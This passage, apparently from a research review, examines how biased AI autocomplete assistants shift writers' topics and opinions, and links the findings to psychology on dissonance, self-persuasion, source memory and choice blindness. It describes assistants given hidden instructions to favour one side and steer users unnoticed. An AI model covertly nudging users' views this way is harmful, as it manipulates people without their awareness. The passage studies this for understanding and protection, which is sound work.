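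Well-written suggestions also made people less demanding. One interviewee admired the "perfectly constructed" sentences and thought they sounded like the work of someone who had researched the topic. In the film-review study, some people wrongly believed that the suggestions came from a search of what others had said about the film. One of them gave the film 5 out of 10 and began writing a mildly positive review. After a series of negative suggestions, they wrote more negatively and said they had "found the reason why it was bad".

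That participant disagreed with the assistant only moderately. Bhat and colleagues found that people whose ratings were close to the assistant's usually did not notice a bias, while some whose ratings were a little further away wrote more strongly than they had intended. When the assistant flatly contradicted people's opinions, they generally noticed this and dismissed its suggestions. Each of these groups included only a handful of people. If the pattern holds more widely, a moderate bias could influence some writers more than an extreme one, because they would be less likely to reject it.

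### Post-hoc personalization

People often edited the suggestions they had accepted. They shortened them, replaced words they would not normally use and added examples from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this post-hoc personalization. Most edits kept the main idea. As one interviewee said, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently."

Another interviewee had planned to write about how social media helps people with unusual interests find each other. The assistant suggested more general sentences about connecting people around the world. The interviewee found these a little generic but accepted them, then used personal experience to explain why they were true. They also deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit made the claim more cautious, but the post still included the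 assistant's general judgment that social media is good for society.

In a finished text like this, the personal story is genuine and the writer typed it, but they told it to support a point the assistant suggested. A log of accepted words would not include the story, so the share of accepted text is a poor measure of how much an assistant has contributed.

### Writing against a suggestion

People can also take up a suggested topic in order to disagree. One interviewee who was critical of social media got an assistant that praised it. The suggestions made this person want to argue back, so they wrote about the same points from the opposite side. In the film-review study, the assistant suggested "but the writing is also pretty good" to one participant. They rejected the suggestion but got a topic from it, and wrote that "the writing of the film was weird".

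Disagreeing with suggestions can also push a writer further than they meant to go. The same participant had at first called the film "okay-ish". After several more favourable suggestions, they exclaimed that it was not a good movie and wrote that.

These cases show how the assistant could have affected people in the 2026 attitude experiments who accepted none of its words, since a rejected suggestion can still affect what the writer does next. But arguing back takes the writer away from the assistant's side, so it can't explain why the attitudes of people who accepted nothing moved towards that side. If anything, arguing back should have made the average shift smaller.

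### Did the suggestions determine the topics?

In the interviews, people described how a suggestion can start a train of thought, but a sample of 19 is too small to show how often this happens. To estimate that, Bhat and colleagues used the logs of the 2023 experiment. After removing incomplete and unusual sessions, they had 1,291 sessions, including 462 from people who wrote without the AI assistant. They used language models and manual checks to identify 20 topics, such as "addiction and distraction" and "global connectivity", and had GPT-4o label the suggestions and the participants' text by topic.

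People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of covering it. In the text they typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. If 20 in 100 people would cover a topic without seeing a suggestion on it, an odds ratio of 3.97 would raise that to about 50 in 100, and one of 1.65 would raise it to about 29.

Word counts followed a similar pattern. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words about it in the finished post, of which 1.95 were the writer's own. Since a full suggestion was at least two sentences long, writers left out most of the suggested text. But for every five words they accepted, they wrote about four more themselves.

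These are correlations, and some of the influence may run from the writer to the model. A language model continues the text it receives, which is why Jakesch and colleagues needed their second hidden instruction. If a writer types "My niece can't put her phone down", the next suggestion will probably be about addiction, and the finished post will cover addiction whether or not the assistant influenced the writer. The calculation also counts suggestions that appear after the writer has raised the topic.

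Popular topics create a similar problem. Friends and family come up often in discussions of social media, so both people and language models are likely to mention them. That would produce a correlation across topics even if nobody read the suggestions. The 3.97 and 1.65 are therefore better read as descriptions of what appeared together than as estimates of the suggestions' effect.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids both problems. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. Those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connectivity and keeping in touch with friends and family. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's posts. Participants wrote about half of that text themselves.

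In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller randomized experiment in which the suggestions favoured a topic but not a side. They asked people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a home-stay site, and analysed 192 of the texts. One assistant tended to suggest hobbies and interests, another work and education, and another hospitality.

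| Assistant's preferred topic | Average words on hobbies and interests | Average words on work and education | Average words on hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Work and education | 7.3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| Hospitality | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

Each group wrote more than the other groups about the topic its assistant was biased toward. The difference was smallest for hospitality, probably because people introducing themselves to guests write about hospitality anyway. The two researchers who labelled the topics knew which assistant each person had, which could have influenced borderline decisions, but they agreed on 87.8% of the labels.

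Poddar and colleagues also found that the differences remained after they adjusted for the number of words people had accepted. They take this as a sign that just seeing a suggestion affects what people write about. The adjusted result is weaker evidence than the comparison in the table, because people chose how much to accept.

Another way to stop the writer from influencing the suggestion is to fix its text in advance. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete an analytical and a creative writing task. Each person got an AI suggestion in a panel for one of the tasks. The researchers compared every response with the prepared suggestion for that task. Responses from people who had never seen the suggestion showed how similar two texts about the same story would be anyway.

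In the analytical task, where the suggestion was a complete answer, vocabulary overlap rose from 0.104 to 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the match in positive and negative tone roughly doubled, from 0.070 to 0.147. Similarity in overall meaning did not rise detectably. In the creative task, where the suggestion was an outline, only the match in tone rose detectably. The suggestions did not save time.

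These effects are modest, and the researchers treat their tests as exploratory. The tests also measured something different from the topics in the social media posts. Two texts about the same short story share much of their meaning, so a general measure of meaning can easily miss a borrowed idea. Participants thought ideas mattered more than wording. Of the 37 who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing.

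### Suggestions as agenda-setting

Bhat and colleagues compare the assistant's influence to agenda-setting, the theory from news research that the public comes to see issues as important when news organizations make them prominent. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press may fail to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling people what to think about". A writing assistant can do something similar by suggesting some points and not others while a person is looking for something to say.

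The comparison to agenda-setting fits the choice of topics well. But agenda-setting research studies which issues people consider important, and the logs only show which ones they wrote about. Someone can write a whole paragraph about addiction because the sentences were easy to write and still think misinformation matters more.

Cohen's distinction also blurs when a topic favours one side. It is hard to write about social media addiction without criticizing social media, so an assistant that keeps raising addiction influences the post's position as well as its subject. The topic of friends and family doesn't favour a side in this way. Both assistants raised it, one to suggest that social media brings them closer and the other that it drives them apart. The introductions for home stays are closer to pure agenda-setting, because writing about a hobby instead of a job doesn't commit anyone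 to an opinion.

### Why people still felt in control

The interviewees generally felt in charge of their writing and knew they could reject a suggestion or edit it later. One noticed in the replay that their post had moved away from their neutral position, but was comfortable with that: "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Another denied being influenced, because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

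The writers were right that they could refuse any sentence, but they had no say in which sentences the assistant offered. Nadia can sincerely approve every suggested sentence about noise or cycling and still send a letter that leaves out deliveries. Feeling in control may also make her accept more suggestions, since a sentence she can delete later seems low-risk.

Accepting an assistant's suggestions can be like getting ideas from a friend, and people often improve their writing by taking up points they had missed. The interviewee who accepted points about fake news and harassment thought about them and found them true. But this person had planned to write about the benefits of social media, and would probably have found the other assistant's points true as well, such as those about staying in touch with friends. Chance decided which assistant they got, so it also decided much of what they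 wrote.

Some people do keep to their own ideas. Three of the 19 interviewees found the assistant mainly intrusive, and one of them noticed how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use those. *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions* (2025), by Khonzoda Umarova and colleagues, also suggests that the writer's own thinking matters. It compared students who used autocomplete with students who used a Socratic assistant. New ideas entered the texts faster with the Socratic assistant, but that difference was much smaller than the one associated with how actively the students were thinking. More active thinkers may also differ in skill or interest, so this doesn't prove that thinking harder would protect everyone.

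Active thinking can also fade during a session. Two interviewees read the suggestions carefully at first, and one recalled doing so until about the fourth sentence. Later, both trusted the assistant enough to press Tab as soon as a suggestion appeared, without reading it to the end.

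## Why would writing a view make a person hold it?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people's own words change their opinions, and they have several competing explanations. The findings on AI assistants best fit the idea that suggestions change which arguments people have in mind while they form an opinion, and fit less well with the most famous explanation, cognitive dissonance. But nobody has run an experiment with a writing assistant that could tell all the explanations apart.

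### New information and trusted sources

Perhaps the participants changed their views because the suggestions gave them facts or arguments they found convincing, which is called informational influence. Nadia may never have considered that closing her street would let children cycle to school. If that argument convinces her, it should matter little whether she reads it in a suggestion, a list or a newspaper. Arguments she already knows should hardly change her view.

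Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new information explained the whole shift. They expected convincing arguments to work gradually, as earlier research on human co-writers had found, but their participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. This doesn't show that the participants' opinions changed that early, because a suggestion can tilt someone's opening sentence while their opinion changes slowly or not at all.

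The researchers also thought that people would have been more aware of the influence if they had consciously weighed new arguments. This is weak evidence too, because the students in Wolfe and Williams's experiment on spanking changed their minds after simply reading a text and still misremembered what they had believed before.

Normative influence means that people adapt their views to meet others' expectations and gain acceptance. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, people went along with a majority against their better judgment and obeyed an authority figure even when they believed they were hurting someone. People may also treat a writing assistant as a social partner. But Jakesch and colleagues presented their assistant as a tool, with no name or personality, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

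Trusting an expert is different from wanting approval. Among participants who shared the assistant's view, 84% said it was knowledgeable and had expertise, and someone who believes that may reasonably treat its suggestions as evidence. If trust causes people's views to shift, telling them that the suggestions come from an unreliable program should reduce the shift. The ratings can't show whether trust was the cause, because participants gave them after writing, and some may have thought the assistant knowledgeable because it had already persuaded them.

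### One dollar or twenty

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, such as "I believe this" and "I said the opposite", and that they try to relieve the discomfort. Since they can't take back what they said, they can relieve it by changing what they believe. The conflict is less troubling if they had a good reason for saying it, such as a large payment.

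In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) treated the total amount of dissonance as depending on a ratio:

D ÷ (D + C)

D is the sum of the thoughts that conflict with what the person said, and C is the sum of the thoughts that support having said it. If D is 4 and C is 1, the ratio D/(D + C) is 0.8. If a large payment raises C to 12, the ratio falls to 0.25. This leads to the surprising prediction that the more money people get for saying something they don't believe, the less they will come to believe it.

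To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford University do two deliberately boring tasks. For half an hour the students put spools on a tray and took them off again, and for another half hour they turned 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to fill in for an absent assistant and tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. The next participant was really a student working for the researchers. A control group did the tasks but was not asked to praise them.

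Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The interview appeared to be part of an unrelated survey by the psychology department. The control group's ratings averaged −0.45, the $20 group's −0.05, and the $1 group's +1.35. With 20 students in each group, the difference between the $1 group and the control group is a d of about 0.8.

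These averages leave out 11 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some had suspected the real purpose, and others had refused the job or told the woman that the tasks were boring. People who won't call a dull task fun are probably hard to convince that it was fun. Leaving them out could make the shift look larger than it was, especially in the $1 group, which lost more of them.

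Dissonance theory predicts that AI-assisted writing will shift opinions most among people who disagree with a suggestion but accept it anyway without a good excuse. Saving time is an excuse, though perhaps a weak one. A bigger problem for this explanation is that writers mostly accept sentences they agree with, so many of them have little conflict to resolve.

### Dissonance in 39 laboratories

Later experiments usually varied how free people felt instead of how much they earned. Researchers asked participants to write an essay against their own view, and either reminded them that they could refuse or told them to start. Someone who had no choice has an excuse for what they wrote, so dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their attitudes more.

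Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most of the students who wrote against their own view argued for higher tuition fees at their own university. Some first heard that writing was voluntary, and others were simply told to write. A third group also heard that it was voluntary, but suggested other policies for the university to look into.

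The reminder made people feel freer to decline (6.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4), but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The 1983 experiment that the researchers used as their model had found a d of 2.40, with ten people per group.

Students who freely wrote in favour of higher fees ended up more favourable to them than students who wrote about other policies (d = 0.26). Their support had risen by 1.00 point on the nine-point scale since they were first asked about two weeks earlier, but support had also risen by 0.47 points in the group that wrote about other policies. Without that comparison group, the effect would have looked roughly twice as large.

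Critics objected that students without the reminder still felt moderately free, so they might have experienced dissonance too. In reply, *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) identified nine earlier studies in which the "low-choice" group had felt even freer. The researchers who ran those studies had still interpreted their results as support for the theory.

Another team reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the unpopular policy, those who felt freer had changed more. Sleegers and colleagues point out that students with strong views may feel less free when they have to argue the other side, and may also be less likely to change their minds. They also note that most of the earlier experiments they list had fewer than 25 people per group, which is far too few to measure a modest effect reliably.

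The replication did not test every version of dissonance theory. Inconsistency may be enough by itself to change people's minds, whether or not they feel they had a choice. The students who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort and conflict than those who wrote about other policies. But among those who had freely written in favour of higher fees, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up the least favourable to them. This is the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort pushes people to change their minds, though those who changed may have already relieved their discomfort by the time they rated it.

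Writing the arguments had an effect of 0.26, close to the shifts of about 0.2 in the 2023 social media experiment. The two effects may still have different causes. In the tuition experiment, the students had to come up with the arguments themselves and knew which side they had to take.

### Inferring an opinion from one's own words

Daryl Bem offered another explanation in the 1960s, called self-perception theory. He argued that people without a firm attitude work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done, much as they would work out what someone else thinks. A student paid $1 to praise a dull task sees no obvious reason to have lied, so concludes that the task was fairly enjoyable. A student paid $20 can explain the praise by the money. Self-perception theory gives the same prediction as dissonance theory without requiring that the student feel any discomfort.

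Psychologists argued about the two theories for years because both can explain the same results. The review *Dissonance and self-perception* proposed that self-perception explains attitude change when people's behaviour is broadly in line with their views, and that dissonance explains it when their behaviour contradicts those views.

On this division, self-perception applies to most AI-assisted writing. If Nadia is undecided, she doesn't contradict herself by approving two sentences in favour of closing her street. But she may read her finished letter, see a strong case for closure and conclude that she supports it. Self-perception should affect undecided people most, and it should work only if they regard the text as expressing their own views, so it matters whether they remember which ideas came from the assistant.

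Vaidis and colleagues note that self-perception does not easily explain the discomfort students reported in the tuition experiment. But those students opposed higher fees before they wrote, rating them about 1.6 out of 9 on average, so the result is less relevant to people who accept sentences they find reasonable on a topic where they can see both sides.

Jakesch and colleagues found some support for self-perception in their data, because the assistant had strongly influenced the people who often accepted its suggestions. But this is weak evidence, since people who already agree with an assistant also tend to accept more of its suggestions.

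### Finding reasons for one side

People who have to argue for a position look for reasons to support it and pay less attention to reasons against it. Psychologists call this biased scanning. It is one form of self-persuasion, in which people convince themselves with arguments they have thought of or developed.

Irving Janis and Bert King tested this in the 1950s. They had some people improvise a speech supporting a position they disagreed with. Others only heard the speech or read out a prepared one, concentrating on their delivery. According to Festinger and Carlsmith's summary, the improvisers moved furthest towards the position. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking of new arguments.

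Festinger and Carlsmith considered the evidence for this explanation "not altogether conclusive". They also wanted to rule it out for their own experiment, since the students paid $1 might have tried harder to make the tasks sound fun. They secretly recorded the conversations and had two people rate them. The $1 students scored slightly lower than the $20 students on all five measures, including how convincing they were. Extra effort is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although a recording of a two-minute conversation can't show which reasons a student silently considered.

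Later experiments on improvising gave mixed results. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* reports that improvising changed attitudes more than passive exposure did, but only on a highly important issue. In *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change*, participants who improvised more did not change their attitudes more. That experiment also varied how much choice people had about giving the speech and, like the 39-laboratory replication, found no overall effect of choice.

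People's opinions can even shift before they write anything. For *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) asked 50 students whether college education should be general or specialized for a career. He then told each student that they would write in support of one side, chosen at random. The students judged whether each of ten arguments, five for each side, was valid, and then answered questions about their opinion. The experiment ended before they wrote any essays.

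Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted arguments for it and rejected those against it. Students who expected to argue for the other side judged both sides' arguments about equally favourably. Their opinions also moved. On a scale from 0 to 20, where higher numbers favour specialized education, students who had initially preferred general education averaged 10.15 if they expected to argue against their view and 6.87 if they expected to defend it.

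Greenwald concluded that assigning people to argue the other side can work largely by making them more open to its arguments. Reading the statements may have contributed too, but it can't alone explain the difference between the groups, because everyone read the same statements and the groups differed in which side they expected to argue for.

A biased writing assistant can prompt people to search for reasons much as an assignment to argue a position does. After a suggestion mentions online bullying, a writer may look for an example of it rather than for a time when social media helped someone. Bhat and colleagues connect post-hoc personalization to self-persuasion because people who personalize a suggestion develop the case for it themselves.

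The assistant also does some of the work that is supposed to persuade the writer. If people are convinced mainly by reasons they find themselves, someone who accepts a whole essay with the Tab key should change their view less than someone who develops one suggested idea. Self-perception theory can lead to the opposite prediction, because the person who accepts the whole essay may have the more one-sided text.

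Vaidis and colleagues mention research in which people were more likely to persuade themselves when they found it easy to come up with arguments. An assistant that keeps supplying the next point may make one side feel unusually easy to defend. Greenwald also listed the possibility that people can tailor arguments to their own beliefs better than anyone else can. Inline suggestions do a little of this tailoring automatically, since the model continues from what the person has just written.

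### Ideas that come to mind first

Reading about an idea makes it more accessible for a while, meaning that it comes to mind more easily. Few people have a ready answer to whether social media is good for society. When asked in a survey, they may think of a few points and answer based on those. Someone who has just seen several suggestions about loneliness is likely to think of loneliness.

Bhat and colleagues cite research on priming, which found that even brief exposure to a concept can affect how people interpret and remember what they come across next. If priming explains the shift in views, reading a suggestion could be enough to cause it, even if people don't accept the suggestion, agree with it or write about it. The shift should also fade as people think about other things, unless they keep seeing similar suggestions.

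Accessibility could explain why autocomplete had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments, because the suggested arguments would have been fresher in people's minds when the survey began. If so, people who read the list again just before the survey should change their views almost as much as people who used the assistant.

Williams-Ceci used the term "biased scanning" for something close to this when she talked to Dolan, describing how the assistant's viewpoints become more accessible in people's working memory. In Janis's version, people actively look for reasons on one side. The difference matters for writing tools because a suggestion the user ignores can make an idea more accessible without prompting them to look for reasons.

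### How the explanations fit the AI findings

The table compares each explanation with four findings from the AI experiments. "Strains" means the explanation needs an extra assumption to account for the finding, not that the finding disproves the explanation.

| Explanation | Suggestions have a stronger effect than a list | Posts lean from the first sentence | Most people notice no bias or influence | Attitudes shift even among people who accept nothing |
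|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Strains | Strains slightly | Neutral | Fits |
| Trust in an expert source | Neutral | Neutral | Fits | Fits |
| Cognitive dissonance | Fits | Neutral | Strains | Strains |
| Self-perception | Fits | Neutral | Fits | Strains |
| Biased scanning | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits if suggestions still guide the search for reasons |
| Accessibility | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

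Low awareness of the bias counts against dissonance as an explanation, because people have to sense a conflict between their views and their text before it can make them uncomfortable. Someone who finds the suggestions reasonable and balanced probably senses little conflict. Low awareness is consistent with trust in an expert as an explanation, since people have more reason to trust a source that seems balanced.

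The participants who accepted no suggestions are the strongest evidence against both the dissonance and self-perception explanations, because their essays contained none of the assistant's words. But the suggestions may have influenced what they typed themselves, and they could have inferred an opinion from those words or felt uncomfortable about them. This evidence is also uncertain because participants chose whether to accept suggestions.

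Accessibility fits all four findings, but it would also fit many other results. It makes no firm prediction about who will change most or how much they need to write. Its most easily disproved prediction is that the shift will fade, and neither attitude study tested that. The explanations can also work together. For example, a suggestion brings loneliness to mind, the writer thinks of a lonely friend, and the writer then sees the finished paragraph as their own considered opinion.

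It is uncertain whether the writing causes the change in attitude. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the shift had something to do with people writing about their views in a more biased way, basing this on older research in which behaviour influenced attitudes. The AI experiments show that biased assistants change both what people write and their attitudes, but the suggestions might change each separately, without the writing affecting the attitudes.

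### An experiment to separate them

The existing experiments can't isolate a mechanism, but Williams-Ceci hopes finding one will lead to better ways of protecting writers. A more decisive experiment could independently vary whether people choose to accept the suggestions and whether the text counts as their own.

The researchers would ask participants for their opinions several weeks in advance, as in the 2026 study. Everyone would then write about standardized tests with the same biased assistant. Half could accept or refuse its suggestions. For the other half, the editor would insert sentences that they couldn't delete. To keep the texts similar, each person in the second group would get the sentences that one person in the first group had accepted, at roughly the same points in the essay.

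Half of the people in each of these groups would write and sign a statement of their own opinion. The rest would draft a statement for a fictional school official to sign. Two control groups would do these writing tasks without an assistant, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of writing for someone else.

If dissonance or self-perception explains the shift, it should be largest when people freely accept suggestions and sign the text themselves. The earlier survey would help tell the two explanations apart, because dissonance should mainly affect people who had opposed the assistant's side, while self-perception should mainly affect those who had been undecided.

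If accessibility or new information is responsible, the shift should be about the same in all four groups with an assistant. A second survey two weeks later could help distinguish between these two explanations, because people may remember a convincing new argument for longer than an idea that was only fresh in their minds. Biased scanning also predicts a shift in all four groups, if people have to think of reasons. To test it, the researchers could ask a random half of each group to add their own example to every suggested point. They could test the effect of trust by telling some participants that the suggestions came from a program that often makes mistakes.

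This would take many people. If the assistant shifted attitudes by d = 0.2, but only among those who both choose the suggestions and sign the text, each of the four groups would need about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting that pattern. That is more than 3,100 people before adding the control groups, and more than the two experiments of the 2026 study had combined.

Some people in the forced groups would also get sentences they strongly disagreed with, which hardly ever happens to those who choose for themselves, and they might turn against the assistant's side out of annoyance. The researchers would need to check for this disagreement by asking everyone how much they agreed with each inserted sentence, but only after the final attitude survey, since the question would draw attention to the bias.

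## Do writers know which ideas were their own?

Writers often don't know which ideas were their own, at least after a week. When people turn a chatbot's ideas into sentences of their own, they later claim most of those ideas as theirs. This could help a biased assistant change opinions, because people have little reason to question a view they think they reached alone. But nobody has shown that forgetting where an idea came from changes what a writer thinks.

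Remembering who supplied an idea is different from feeling that a text is one's own or naming oneself as its author. Nadia may remember that the assistant suggested the point about cycling to school, still feel that the letter is hers because she agrees with it, and sign it without mentioning the assistant.

### How people work out where an idea came from

Source memory is memory of where an idea or sentence came from. Someone can remember a joke perfectly but forget who told it. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the leading theory, which is that people infer the source of a memory from its other features, such as what they saw and heard, where they were, how they felt and how much thinking they did. An argument is probably Nadia's own if she remembers struggling to find it, and probably her neighbour's if she remembers the neighbour's voice. When such details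 are faint, people rely on rougher clues, such as how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind.

Text that blends a writer's words with AI suggestions offers few of these clues. A suggestion appears in the same window as the writer's own words, at the same moment and on the same subject, and looks the same once accepted. Effort still helps writers tell the two apart, but they also put effort into judging and editing suggestions, and may later mistake this for the effort of coming up with the idea.

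### Improving someone else's idea

Psychologists began studying a similar mistake, called unconscious plagiarism or cryptomnesia, long before language models existed. In Perfect and Stark (2012), *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, students in groups of four took turns suggesting new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. They then improved some of the ideas in three ways each, imagined others, and did not see the rest again. A week later, 27 of them tried to list only the ideas they had suggested themselves.

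Each student wrongly claimed an average of 0.26 ideas from those they had not seen again, 0.50 from those they had imagined, and about 1.4 from an equal number they had improved. More than a third of the improved ideas that students listed as their own had come from someone else, compared with about a sixth of the ideas they had not seen again. A second experiment, which used suggestions for improving student life, had a similar result.

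The students were just as likely to claim an idea they had improved for an older person as one they had improved for themselves, so they weren't claiming ideas because they had tailored them to their own lives. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, imagining an idea someone else had improved did not lead people to claim it. Perfect and Stark therefore think people claim these ideas because they did the improving themselves, which takes much the same kind of thinking as having an idea and is later confused with it.

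This resembles post-hoc personalization, in which writers rework the suggestions they accept. If the same effect occurs with AI suggestions, people who edit them should claim more of them as their own than people who accept them unchanged. However, writing three improvements to an idea takes more thought than replacing a word in a suggestion, and the ideas in these experiments came from other students in the room.

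People also make this mistake with machines. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" finding words in puzzles, and later recalled some of the computer's words as their own. Similarity between partners may make the confusion worse. *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* reports that people made more mistakes about whose idea was whose when their partner was of the same sex, though not when they had to recall both partners' ideas at once. Users might therefore find it especially hard to tell their own ideas from those of an assistant that imitates their style, but these experiments did not test that.

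### A week after working with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) ran a direct test with a language model in *The AI Memory Gap*, recruiting 184 people in the US and UK. Each person gave five ideas, of a few words each, for each of eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans. They then gave a sentence about each idea. Participants had to copy half of the ideas and half of the sentences from a chatbot in a side panel, and they wrote the rest alone.

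About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether they had produced the idea and the wording alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the researchers would test their memory.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
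| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |

People were least accurate on both questions when the idea and the sentence came from different sources. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, participants claimed 62% of the chatbot's ideas as their own, which is worse than chance. When the chatbot had also written the sentence, they claimed 21%. Putting the chatbot's idea into their own words thus made people about three times as likely to think they had come up with it.

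Participants remembered some of what came from them and what came from the chatbot. Among the sentences they had written themselves, they claimed 92% of their own ideas as theirs, but also 62% of the chatbot's. They also seem to have used the wording of a sentence to judge whose idea it was. The test displayed only the sentences, and 58% of participants mentioned using features such as tone, grammar or length to decide. Wording is a misleading clue when the idea came from one source and the sentence from the other, so the poor results for mixed authorship may be partly due to this clue and not only to weaker memory. Nadia could make the same mistake when she rereads her letter and recognizes her own phrasing.

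Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence about the source of an idea was 85 when they had done everything themselves and 80 when they had put the chatbot's idea into words. When authorship was mixed, they were no more confident when they identified the source correctly than when they got it wrong.

Writers might find it harder to remember the source of an inline suggestion than of a chatbot's answer, because the suggestion appears inside their text and they don't have to copy it from a separate panel. But people are less likely to confuse the few ideas in a letter than 40 ideas from one long session. Zindulka and colleagues chose problems unlikely to provoke strong opinions and did not measure attitudes. Their experiment shows that people lose track of who had an idea, but it doesn't show that this makes them agree with the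 idea.

### Feeling like the owner and signing as the author

People may also leave the AI's name off a text when they know that it wrote the words. In Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 30 people each produced four postcards about an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of one that GPT-3 had written, chose one from three that GPT-3 had written, and received one they had no influence over. They then published all four on a website and filled in the author's name.

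The researchers also asked people who each text should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI". People generally placed the AI-written postcards closer to the AI. Yet for each of the three kinds of AI-written postcard, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI as an author. People felt more in control when they edited a postcard than when they just received one, but editing did not detectably change whose text they thought it was.

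In a second study, 96 people received one postcard that they believed an AI had written and another that they believed a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written. They then chose each postcard's author from a list. For the first postcard, 71 people credited the AI, and for the second, 79 credited Sasha. In the first study, only 7 of 30 people had credited the AI for a postcard they simply received, but they had to think of naming it themselves. The list probably explains much of the difference, although the studies also differed in other ways.

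Participants filled in the author's name soon after getting the text, so forgetting can't explain these omissions. Some saw no need to credit software. One described the AI as "just a tool" for expressing the writer's own message. In the first study, 17 of the 30 people thought disclosure should not be mandatory.

A signature is therefore poor evidence of what someone remembers, and even a feeling of ownership is a poor guide to what they believe, because people can think a text belongs to the AI and still agree with every word. Self-perception theory applies only if writers treat the text as a statement of their own views, but the postcards took no position on any issue, and the researchers asked people who should own them, not whether they agreed with them. Someone who remembers exactly which sentences came from an assistant may still infer, from having approved them, that they hold the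 opinion expressed.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose. To produce it with moral opinions, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, for example that governments should not monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing statements with the opposite meaning but leaving the ratings unchanged, so someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to support it.

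The participants then read three of their answers aloud and explained them, without knowing that the researchers had reversed two. They corrected just under half of the reversed answers, usually assuming that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who did not know the participants' original views judged that 53% clearly argued for the opposite of what they had first said. Even when people had originally chosen an answer at either end of the scale, they missed about a third of the reversals.

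Hall and colleagues explained the trick immediately afterwards, so they could not find out whether opinions stayed changed. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. In two experiments, 140 and 232 people rated political proposals on a tablet by marking a line from 0 to 100. The software then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite half of the scale. Half of the participants only had to confirm the answers, and the other half also gave reasons. Both groups could change any answer, but participants accepted about half of the altered ones.

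Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. Because the software chose at random which answers to alter, the fairest test compares all altered answers with all unaltered ones, whether or not people accepted the change. In the two experiments, opinions on the altered proposals moved 13 and 12 points towards the false answer within minutes, and about 5 and 7 points of this shift remained a week later. The participants had received no new arguments, so information from the researchers can't explain the shift.

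Among people who accepted a false answer, those who gave reasons moved about 10 points further than those who only confirmed it. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people partly persuaded themselves. But people who had to give reasons also corrected more answers, so those who still accepted a false answer may already have held weaker opinions. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points in each experiment, which could be chance. How long people spent arguing for a false answer they had accepted made no detectable difference to how far they moved.

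Evidence on voting is mixed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) shifted people's voting intentions before a Swedish election by altering their survey answers. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no such shift in Argentina. Participants there were less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the change, which suggests that they retained some trace of their original opinion.

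### How similar is this to approving an AI edit?

Suppose Nadia writes in a letter that she is unsure about closing her street, and an AI tool rewrites her paragraph to mildly support closure. Writers often approve AI drafts with few changes, so she may too. If a neighbour then asks about the letter, she might defend closure as though she had always supported it. Like the survey participants, she would be explaining a position she had approved without having chosen it.

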